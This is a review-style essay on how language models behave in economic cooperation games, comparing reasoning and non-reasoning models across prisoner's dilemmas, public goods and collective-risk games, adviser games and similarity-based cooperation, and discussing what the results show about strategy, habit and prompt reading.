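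The order of the options may have inflated some of the differences. Option A was always the cooperative choice in two games and always the penalty in two others, where players could pay to penalise someone who had behaved badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked option A in 396 of its 400 answers across these four games. A model biased towards the first option would look both generous and eager to punish, and reasoning might only remove that bias. Li and Shirado leave randomising the order to future work. The dictator game avoids the problem because the model names a number instead of picking an option. Every pair still gave less with reasoning, but the GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen pairs, which had the largest drops in the other two cooperation games, had smaller drops here.

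DeepSeek R1 acted selfishly in some games but not in others. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but it gave away 28 points in the dictator game. In all 100 trials of one penalty game, it also gave up 6 points to penalise a player who had taken from someone else. Affonso found that R1 cooperated more than V3 across ten cooperation games, several of them repeated, which is the opposite of Li and Shirado's result. R1 may cooperate when later rounds can reward cooperation, but the two studies also used different prompts.

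Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth, so a group can gain at most 4,000. Groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 on average, and groups of o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds. GPT-4o then cut its contributions, so cooperation was not a fixed default for GPT-4o.

The players did not know how many rounds there would be, so o1's play is hard to describe as good strategy. If all four players used grim trigger (contributing until someone holds back, then never again), a player who held back would gain 50 points once and lose 100 in each later round. Contributing would therefore earn more whenever the chance of another round was above one third. No player can arrange this alone, and mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but four copies of o1 still missed most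 of the available gain.

### Groups that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the players enforce contributions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. It then chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 tokens from the recipient.

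The four traditional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none gave 5 or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. Llama 3.3 70B joined the group with sanctions more than 99 per cent of the time, while o1-mini joined it 28 per cent of the time.

Sanctions can make contributing the selfish choice. In a group of seven, a contribution of 20 returns 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6 tokens, so keeping everything saves 15.4, but six punishment tokens would cost the free-rider 18. o1-mini did not gain by free-riding. Its groups earned 39.8 tokens per player per round, slightly less than the 40 that everyone receives when nobody contributes or sanctions anyone, while groups of GPT-4o earned 48.1.

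The prompts asked every model to write down its reasons, so the experiment does not compare reasoning with no reasoning, despite the paper's title. The prompt for choosing a group even said to "reason deeply". Llama did so and kept contributing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has adjustable reasoning, contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This trend goes against the paper's main claim, though the high setting had only one run, and its players earned just 37 tokens a round.

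### Models told to earn points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the doubt about the goal by instructing models to maximise their own points. It tested five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices and the lower price earns a bonus. In single rounds, the older GPT-4o often cooperated, but the newer models defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so even with reasoning switched off and no chance to explain its choice.

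Models can therefore defect without written reasoning, at least when the prompt gives them a selfish goal. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models, which would make the two kinds less distinct.

They then changed the games so that cooperation could be the better choice. In one version, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In another, partners changed but players could see each other's records. A third let players hand their move to a mediator, a published rule that might cooperate only if everyone uses it. The fourth allowed contracts. In their prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the players agree that anyone who betrays a cooperator pays the victim 2, cooperation earns more whatever the other player does. Betraying a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the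 2 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when every player defects and 1 when every player cooperates. Payments under contracts can raise a single model's score above 1.

| Version | Average of all players | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
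| Single round | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Reputation (partner's record only) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.45 |

Models that defected in single rounds often cooperated once cooperating raised their scores, as we would expect if they were acting strategically rather than defecting out of fixed habit. Switching on Gemini's reasoning made little difference. GPT-4o often failed to use a good mediator. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which high-scoring models spread, and the average score rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediators and contracts.

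The newer models still made strategic mistakes. GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and the repeated traveler's dilemma. In the reputation games, the models tended to cooperate more when further rounds were less likely, although the incentives favour the opposite.

### When reasoning supports cooperation

A game in which cooperation is always the better move can distinguish good reasoning from greed. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such game, in which two players each choose a green or a blue project. They earn 8 points each if both choose green, 7 each if they differ and 3 each if both choose blue. Green, the cooperative choice, therefore earns a player more whatever the other does. Three older models without reasoning chose green only about 60 per cent of the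 time, often because they were copying an opponent who chose blue. Three newer reasoning models always chose green, except once when their thinking effort was set to its lowest level.

In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents, the newer models cooperated at least as often overall as the older ones. Claude's rate was 57 per cent in both generations, and OpenAI's rose from 43 to 54 per cent. Against generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 final rounds, even with reasoning set to high or maximum, while GPT-5.2 defected in all 90. Whatever its cause, Claude's cooperation in final rounds is more than a reflex that disappears when the model has time to reason.

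*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), attributes cooperation to reasoning about fairness. In one of its games, two copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points. Each pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 points and gets half the resource, worth 1 point, for a gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

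When prompted to make the most profit in the current round, the models settled at the equilibrium. They moved to low bids under a longer prompt, but that prompt already contained much of the reasoning. It included an explanation that lowering bids together would benefit everyone, and advice to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

The other game was a Cournot game, in which producers choose quantities and a larger total lowers the price. Two copies began at the equilibrium of 5 units each, for a profit of 25 each, and by round five had cut output to 3.75 each, for a profit of 28.1. Yao and colleagues calculated from these quantities how much weight each player gave to the other's profit. The weight rose from 0 to 1, then fell near the end, reaching 0 in the last round.

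A concern for fairness should not fade as the game nears its end. A player who holds back only while the other can reciprocate would produce the same curve, so strategic cooperation explains the results at least as well. Yao and colleagues also found that cooperation failed in larger groups when players saw only the total quantity, although the total is enough to calculate profits. They take this as a sign of built-in fairness. But a player who sees only the total can't tell who stopped cooperating, which makes strategic cooperation harder too.

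### Capability, habit or textbook answer

One interpretation is that the model could always have played for points, and reasoning gives it room to work out how. The green-and-blue game and GPT-5.2's defection in final rounds support this. The older reasoning models fit less well. Groups of o1 and o1-mini earned less than groups of GPT-4o in repeated games, so reasoning had not made them better at earning points there.

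Reasoning training seems more likely to have replaced one habit with another in those models. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier in single runs, Llama gave about 94 per cent of its tokens at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5, and o1-mini free-rode in at least 69 per cent of cases at all three. Li and Shirado suggest that such a habit could come from developers often judging reasoning on exams and board games where success means beating others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports behaviour that would fit this explanation. OpenAI's o3 wrote about leverage, bargaining positions and negotiation 373 times in tasks where it lost nothing by helping others. But a habit of defecting cannot explain how readily the newer models in *CoopEval* took up contracts and mediators. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), OpenAI models, even o1-preview, went from no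 cooperation to perfect coordination in a public goods game once the players could exchange non-binding messages.

Models may also be recognising a textbook exercise and giving the textbook answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt named the public goods game. When they described a "community project" instead, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent. That was a single run, and the new prompt also invited the model to consider the community's success, so removing the name may not have caused the drop. Recognition is a plausible explanation for defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, which appears in many textbooks, but less plausible for contracts that the models had to write themselves.

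### Separating reasoning from the rest of training

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 cannot show which interpretation is right, because the two models may differ in training data, size and preference training as well as in reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models from one family are similar enough to compare, but de Melo and colleagues treat these differences as a serious limitation of their own comparison.

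Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a better test, but the results differ by model. Cooperation collapsed in Qwen3-30B but changed little in Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), removing written reasoning mainly made cooperation erratic from run to run. This method isolates only the effect of writing out the reasoning. A model with reasoning switched off still keeps what it learned from reasoning training, which may be why de Melo and colleagues' newer models did so well at minimal effort. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train copies of one model with and without rewards for reasoning, then test each copy with and without written steps.

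### Written reasons as evidence

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons that models gave for their contributions. Cooperative arguments appeared in 91.5 per cent of the reasons from models that grew more cooperative and 28.1 per cent of those from models that increasingly defected. The researchers had grouped the models by their behaviour, so this mainly shows that the reasons matched the actions. They would also match if a model chose first and made up its reasons afterwards. The cooperative group also mentioned maximising its payoff more often than the defecting group, 84.5 per cent against 50.7.

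Researchers can't see the full reasoning of many commercial models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini return only summaries of their chains of thought. The o1 models' reasoning is hidden and takes place before they write the explanation that a prompt requests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* concedes that written reasoning may rationalise choices, but argues that consistent patterns across runs still capture something of the decision. However, those patterns could also appear if a model rationalised its choices the same way each time. Models can also take their reasons from the prompt. One of Yao and colleagues' players explained a low bid by citing the "Key Insight" in its instructions.

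In Li and Shirado's first experiment, GPT-4o's cooperation in the same game fell from 96 to 33 per cent when it wrote out its reasons first, which shows that writing reasons can change a choice. The experiment does not show whether the content of the reasons mattered or the request for analysis was enough. An experimenter could test this by editing the reasoning before the model answers, for instance by replacing a sentence about self-interest with one about the group's earnings. If the choice stayed the same, the original sentence probably did not decide it.

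## Changing the stakes and asking what the model knows

If a model cooperates because of the payoffs, it should behave differently when the payoffs change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests this with five models in a game where cooperating may protect more than the model gives up, protect less, or achieve nothing. The researchers separately asked the models which of two plans had the higher payoff, to compare each model's answers with its moves.

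### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees all six contributions. The target is 120 units. If the pool reaches it, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If the pool falls short, a lottery destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Contributions are never refunded. Splitting the target equally gives a fair share of 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

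Suppose that p is 0.1. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 0.9 × 40 = 36 units. If everyone pays the fair share, each is sure to keep 20. When p is 0.9, contributing nothing leaves an average of only 0.1 × 40 = 4 units, while paying the fair share still leaves 20. The two plans have the same average payoff at p = 0.5. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 units in total when p is above 0.5.

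A player's best response also depends on the others. If the other five pay the fair share, the sixth faces the same choice between a certain 20 and an average of 40(1 − p). If the others pay nothing, the sixth can add at most 40 units, too few to meet the target, so contributing is a waste. Everyone paying nothing is therefore an equilibrium even at high risk. In the original experiment with these rules, published in 2008, half of the human groups met the target when p was 0.9, and none did when p was 0.1.

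A model that pays the same at both risks is not necessarily ignoring them, because it may be very averse to risk. Someone who values money in proportion to its square root would keep everything at p = 0.1, since 0.9 × √40 ≈ 5.7 and √20 ≈ 4.5, and would switch to the fair share at a risk of about 0.29. Economists describe stronger aversion with a parameter γ, which is 0 for a player who cares only about the average and ½ for the square root. Such a player prefers the certain 20 when

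γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which comes to 0.85 at p = 0.1. If γ is 1 or more, losing everything is so bad that any positive risk justifies paying. A player may also contribute out of concern for the others' savings.

Neither motive can explain a contribution at zero risk, because missing the target then costs nothing and the payment makes the contributor poorer without helping anyone. The same is true once the outcome is settled, either because the pool already holds 120 or because the remaining rounds cannot bring it to that total. Contributing is then a dominated action unless the catastrophe is certain. A model that still pays may be following a default, making an error or applying a rule, such as always paying its share.

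### Six copies of one model

The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B because companies might run models like these as agents in large numbers. They used non-reasoning versions of Qwen and Grok. Each model filled all six seats in ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 1.

The base prompt called the pool a "climate account", told the players that the group "must" reach its target, and mentioned the equal split twice. It did not give the player a goal. A second prompt replaced the climate theme and the "must" with neutral wording. A third kept that wording and added that the player valued only its own final cash. The table gives the average contribution per player at risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, in that order.

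| Model | Base prompt | Neutral wording | Own cash as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9, 20.6, 21.2 | 18.0, 20.9, 21.2 | 0.3, 19.8, 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 19.9, 20.0, 20.0 | 1.4, 20.2, 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0, 20.0, 19.8 | 0.4, 19.4, 19.4 | 0.2, 7.7, 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0, 18.4, 18.4 | 18.1, 18.9, 18.6 | 4.8, 6.4, 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4, 31.9, 38.2 | 39.8, 39.4, 40.0 | 36.7, 36.7, 38.7 |
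| Best for the group's average payoff | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 20 |

Under the base prompt, four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at any other level. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk and the fair share at every positive risk, however large the risk was.

The models wasted money in different ways. In 99.7 per cent of cases, Gemini paid exactly 2 units in every round, which is ideal when the risk is above 0.5 but wasteful when it is lower. Claude paid slightly more than its share and usually stopped once the pool was full. Grok's groups filled the pool after about seven rounds, and each player then paid another 13 units. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's kept 5.

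Qwen paid 2 in almost every round until the last, when 95 per cent of its players paid nothing. Only 2 of its 110 groups reached the target, but all 110 would have if every player had repeated its ninth move. A player who has paid 18 units has 22 left. If the other five each pay 2 in the last round, paying 2 as well secures the remaining 20. Refusing leaves an average of 2.2 units at p = 0.9, and only 19.8 even at p = 0.1. Qwen stopped just as often when the group needed its payment as when it did not, so it seems to have responded to the round number and not the incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting in the last round can show foresight.

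### Rewording the prompt and stating a goal

At zero risk, most models contributed about as much under the neutral wording, so the words "must" and "climate" were not the main reason they contributed. Contributions also didn't depend on the hint that the players split the target equally. When the researchers removed it from the base prompt, at risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, no model contributed noticeably less. Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units and Grok's from 35.3 to 40, so the hint had been lowering their contributions. But no prompt at zero risk removed both the normative words and the hint, so the suggested 2 per round might still have influenced a model there.

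Two further rewordings kept every rule and the hint. One of them cut Grok's average at low and high risk from 35.1 units to 20.6, so Grok's generosity looks more like a reaction to the prompt than a stable value. The other four models' averages moved by at most 1 unit.

Stating the goal had a much larger effect. At zero risk, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing, Qwen paid far less, and Grok hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Luna became the only model to pay little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Its groups all missed the target at p = 0.1, leaving each player an average of about 0.9 × (40 − 7.7) = 29 units. That is less than the 36 from paying nothing but more than the 20 from paying the fair share. Qwen paid 10.1 units at p = 0.9 but never reached the target, so its players could expect only about 3 units, less than if they had all paid nothing or all paid the fair share.

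Claude and Gemini still paid the full fair share at p = 0.1, even with the selfish goal. They may have been very averse to losing everything, or they may have returned to the default once the prompt included any risk. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting each player keep 10 units after a catastrophe. A player with γ = 1 values money by its logarithm, so holding on to all 40 units would be worth 0.9 × ln 40 + 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 3.55, while paying the fair share and keeping a certain 20 would be worth ln 20 ≈ 3.00. This player would stop contributing, and a model would need far stronger risk aversion to justify continuing to pay.

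### Scripted partners

In another design, one model played with five programs that contributed 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. The model was shown their past moves but not told that they were programs. If the partners always contribute 0, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, it reaches the target without the model's help, so the model's best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. The table gives the model's average contribution over the ten rounds and how much of that it contributed after the outcome was settled.

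| Model | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 | Paid after settlement, partners pay 0 | Paid after settlement, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

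Every model paid something in every game. Only 186 of the 1,000 games, some of which included partners who copied the group's average, were exactly optimal, and in all of those the best total happened to be the fair share. Early payments are weak evidence of a default, though, because a player needs a few rounds to learn what its partners do. This does not explain payments made after settlement, when more money could not help. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost entirely stopped paying at that point, while Qwen and Grok continued. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of these late payments could be addition errors.

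The phrase "without adaptation" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for most of the models, which adapted to what their partners did but not to the level of risk. For every model except Grok, the fixed amount its partners contributed explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in its own contributions. The level of risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5 per cent, whereas it would explain half for a player who always gave the best response.

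Qwen adjusted to its partners in the wrong direction. It contributed most when they contributed nothing, as if making up for their shortfall, even though the target was out of reach. With partners who contributed 2 units in every round, it again skipped its last contribution, and 47 of its 50 groups missed the target by exactly 2 units. Grok mostly followed its own opening move. It opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 games and then tended to repeat that amount.

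### Mixed groups

A model's habits can look harmless in a group of six copies because every player shares them. The researchers therefore also tested every pair of models, with every possible split of the six seats. Six Gemini players had always reached the target, but five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The pool usually stood at 108 before the last round, and five payments of 2 brought it to 118, short of the target. Five Claude or five Grok players always succeeded with one Qwen player because they had paid more than their share in earlier rounds.

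Some models also benefited from generous partners. When playing with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Claude and Gemini saved money mainly by stopping when the pool was full, whereas Luna held back before then. Luna's behaviour is closer to strategic free-riding, but games with partners that follow fixed rules give better evidence of a best response than games with partners that may react.

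Within a group, a player who contributes less always earns more, because all six players face the same pool and the same lottery. This matters if users keep the agents that earn most. To test the effect, the researchers simulated a population in which agents copied higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen spread most. At p = 0.9, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In larger populations with random groups, agents also competed with members of other groups, and Gemini spread most at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Selecting agents by earnings can therefore favour or eliminate the same cooperative default, depending on whom they compete with.

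### Right answers, unchanged contributions

To find out whether the models could compare the payoffs, the researchers repeated the base-prompt games at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and questioned one player in rounds 1, 5 and 10. They asked each question in a separate call and kept the answer out of the game. The models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly, but the prompt contained those answers.

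A harder question described two plans for the whole game. In plan A, the player contributes 2 every round, the group reaches the target, and the player finishes with 20. In plan B, the player contributes nothing, the group misses the target, and the player keeps 40 unless disaster occurs. The model had to choose the plan with the higher average payoff or answer that they were equal. The table shows how the answers and the same player's contributions changed between low and high risk.

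| Model | Chose plan B at 0.1, then 0.9 (%) | Units paid at 0.1, then 0.9 | Correct at all three risks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100, 0 | 20.2, 21.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100, 3 | 20.0, 20.0 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93, 7 | 20.0, 19.6 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100, 100 | 18.0, 18.0 | 33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77, 67 | 32.8, 34.4 | 46 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna changed their answers almost completely while contributing nearly the same amount, so an inability to compare the two averages is unlikely to explain why they paid at low risk. This resembles the knowing–doing gap in the concert game, where GPT-4 could predict turn-taking but did not use the prediction. Qwen, by contrast, answered that paying nothing was better at every risk, which is wrong at p = 0.9, and then paid 18 units anyway.

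The gap does not show that the three successful models knew their best response. The question gave them the two plans worth comparing and what the group would do under each, whereas a player has to find the plans and guess the group's behavior. The question barred only text after the answer, so a model could write out a calculation first, while the game prompt called for only the decision. This difference may explain some of the gap. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* itself suggests that a question may prompt calculation while a request to act triggers a default behavior.

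A very risk-averse player could also answer correctly and still choose the fair share, because the question was about the average payoff and not about which plan the player preferred. Setting the risk to zero would have removed that possibility, but the researchers did not ask the question in that condition, or when the prompt stated the selfish goal. Asking it with the selfish goal stated would be the most informative. If a model accepted that goal and correctly identified the plan with the higher average payoff, choosing the other plan would be harder to justify.

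### Is fair sharing a reasonable reading of the prompt?

The base prompt doesn't include an instruction to earn as much as possible. It mentions a final cash payoff, but it also gives the group a target and describes missing it as a disaster. An assistant trained to follow instructions could reasonably treat reaching the target as its task. In that case, the risk of disaster is irrelevant, and paying 2 per round is the obvious way to split the contributions.

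This account fits Claude and Gemini well. They paid until the group reached the target or could no longer reach it, then stopped. When the prompt gave them a selfish goal, they also stopped paying at zero risk. A rule that ignored the situation would not produce those changes. The models may have competently pursued the goal that the prompt seemed to imply. The label "default" obscures that possibility because it describes only their flat response to risk.

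The account fits the other models less well. Grok kept paying after the target was safe, and Qwen caused its groups to miss the target. Luna paid nothing at zero risk under the same prompt, so it was not trying to reach the target regardless of the consequences. An unstated goal also cannot explain why Claude and Gemini paid the fair share at p = 0.1 after the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered.

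The researchers tested only one wording of the selfish goal and no goal about the group's earnings, so it is unclear whether stating any goal makes models attend to the payoffs or whether the selfish instruction just discourages paying. Telling models to maximise the group's average payoff would help distinguish these explanations, because paying nothing is also the best way to meet that goal when the risk is low. If the models then stopped contributing at p = 0.1, their earlier payments would look more like a result of how they interpreted the task.

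Some dominated actions do not look generous. In the green-and-blue game of de Melo and colleagues, the older models that copied an opponent's blue choice lost points. A tendency to copy can explain that mistake, but a general tendency to cooperate cannot.

Models also respond differently from one another when every payoff grows by the same factor. Huynh and colleagues compared how six models' cooperation varied across ten payoff scales in the prisoner's dilemma. Nine of the fifteen pairs of models showed negative correlations, and the average correlation was −0.08. A shared, human-like concern about high stakes is therefore unlikely to explain their behavior.

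### Advisers who did not use the equilibrium

A model may have a good reason not to use a strategy it knows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game between an adviser and a receiver. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match the number. The adviser wants the action to be higher than the number by a known bias b. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the one that player prefers.

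Full honesty is not an equilibrium when b is positive, because an adviser would gain by exaggerating to a receiver who trusted it. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. With b = 0.12, the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers the response of 0.13 if it sees a lower number and 0.63 if it sees a higher one. In general, each interval is 4b longer than the one before it.

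Eight models sent 39,569 messages. Without a hint, they usually announced the true number plus their bias, and did not use these intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Asking them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made little difference.

When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models could often construct those intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent, and the four models without reasoning never did. The original scoring program had missed much of this ability, partly because it read "Interval 7" as the number 7.

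The hint may have helped the models recall a textbook formula instead of working out the equilibrium. To check, the researchers told them there were more intervals than was possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes corrected the mistake, giving an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent and otherwise tended to use labels that fitted the wrong number. Gemini therefore provides the strongest evidence that a model could compute the strategy and not just produce it when prompted.

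Using the equilibrium would not have helped the advisers. The study's receiver was a statistical program that learned how each model's messages related to the true numbers, so it could subtract a constant exaggeration. With that exaggeration removed, the adviser's average loss was about b², or 0.0144 at b = 0.12. The equilibrium would have raised the loss to 0.0496, because the messages would give the receiver less information. In practice, giving the hint increased the adviser's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

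Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models had the strategic ability but not the propensity to use it. Showing that they lacked the propensity requires a setting where using the ability would raise their payoff. Here, a purely selfish adviser who understood the receiver would also have avoided the equilibrium. The models' usual message, the true number plus the bias, was not strictly honest either. A trusting receiver who took it literally would choose exactly the action the adviser wanted, so the message could come from a habit of adding the bias or from an attempt to exploit such a receiver. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, models at low risk lowered their average payoff by choosing a plan that didn't match their answers.

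### Cooperation with similar players

Copies of a model may cooperate because they expect to choose alike. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested whether such cooperation depends on the partner being a copy or on the expectation of similar behaviour. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy whose choices matched, so their apparent loyalty to copies was a response to the expected match.

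*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* varies the stated similarity from 0 to 100 per cent. In a single prisoner's dilemma, six of its nine models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, doing so in 70 per cent of cases, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

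The threshold depends on what a player expects the other to do if it does not reason alike. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and s is the chance that the other player makes the same choice because it reasons alike. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperation earns 3s on average and defection earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above one third. If the other player otherwise does the opposite, cooperation still earns 3s, but defection earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperation is better only when s is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). The models' written reasoning was usually based on the first assumption, though a few examples were based on the second.

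That reasoning was mostly about the player's own payoff and rarely about both players' total welfare. The models also adjusted sensibly when the payoffs changed, especially with more reasoning effort. This supports strategic cooperation more than fixed habit, at least for players who accept that their own choice is evidence about a similar player's choice. But some models reacted to the mere mention of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told the score was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were only random noise.

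Expecting others to choose as you do cannot explain the contributions made at low risk in the collective-risk game. If all six players were certain to act alike at p = 0.1, each would keep an average of 36 units by contributing nothing, or a guaranteed 20 by contributing. A player who wanted the higher average would still contribute nothing.

Za and colleagues also found that telling models to act "rationally" had opposite effects in different model families. This may be because the word does not specify whether a player should treat a similar player's choice as fixed or as linked to its own. A goal stated in points or cash leaves less room for interpretation. Still, after observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, Za and colleagues could predict its behaviour in new ones well enough to explain about half of the variation on average.

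### Stated values and forced choices

A gap between a model's answers and its choices is harder to interpret when the question is about values, because such a question has no correct answer, unlike the plan question in the collective-risk game. Mahajan and colleagues compared models' rankings of 16 values with the choices those models made in 3,000 dilemmas. The values came from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models.

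When the abstract questions allowed "equal" and "depends", the models gave those answers in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons. The rankings excluded these answers, so their closer agreement with the forced choices applies only to the preferences the models stated. A low correlation under forced choice may mean that a model had no strong preference, rather than that it acted against one.

The question format also affected whether more capable models appeared more consistent. When the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, the stated values of more capable models agreed better with their forced choices, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models that had a general capability score. When both kinds of question forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A claim that more capable models act more consistently on their values could therefore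 depend on which answers the experimenter allows.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices matched theirs less well than before. The instruction was less effective than the single goal of keeping cash had been for Claude and Gemini in the collective-risk game. One likely reason is that a model given 16 values must still decide which of them a dilemma involves, whereas the cash goal gives a clear answer when there is no risk.

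## Opponents built to exploit cooperation

Self-play cannot show whether a cooperative model is easy to exploit, because none of its cooperative copies tries to exploit it. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain at an agent's expense because the agent fails to adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round, and so do two players of tit for tat. The two strategies differ only when an opponent defects. Against someone who defects in every round, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing, while tit for tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later round.

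The scripted partners in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, even those who never contributed, did not try to exploit cooperation either, since they ignored the model's moves. The opponents in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) ignored them too, cooperating at random with a fixed probability. A player cannot influence such an opponent, so defecting is the best response in every round. The paper found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 nevertheless cooperated more than people do, and seldom retaliated when defections were rare. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite fault in GPT-4, which never cooperated again after its opponent defected once.

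Exploiting another player is harder than defecting against them. Defecting earns 5 points only if the other player cooperates, so a clever opponent has to cooperate often enough to keep the other player cooperating.

### Extortion by a fixed rule

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described such an opponent in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Their extortioner uses what they called a zero-determinant strategy, which ensures that over a long game

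(own score − 1) = k × (other's score − 1).

Scores are averages per round, and mutual defection pays 1. With k = 3, the extortioner gains 3 points above 1 for every point the other player gains above 1, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that the rule requires only the outcome of the previous round.

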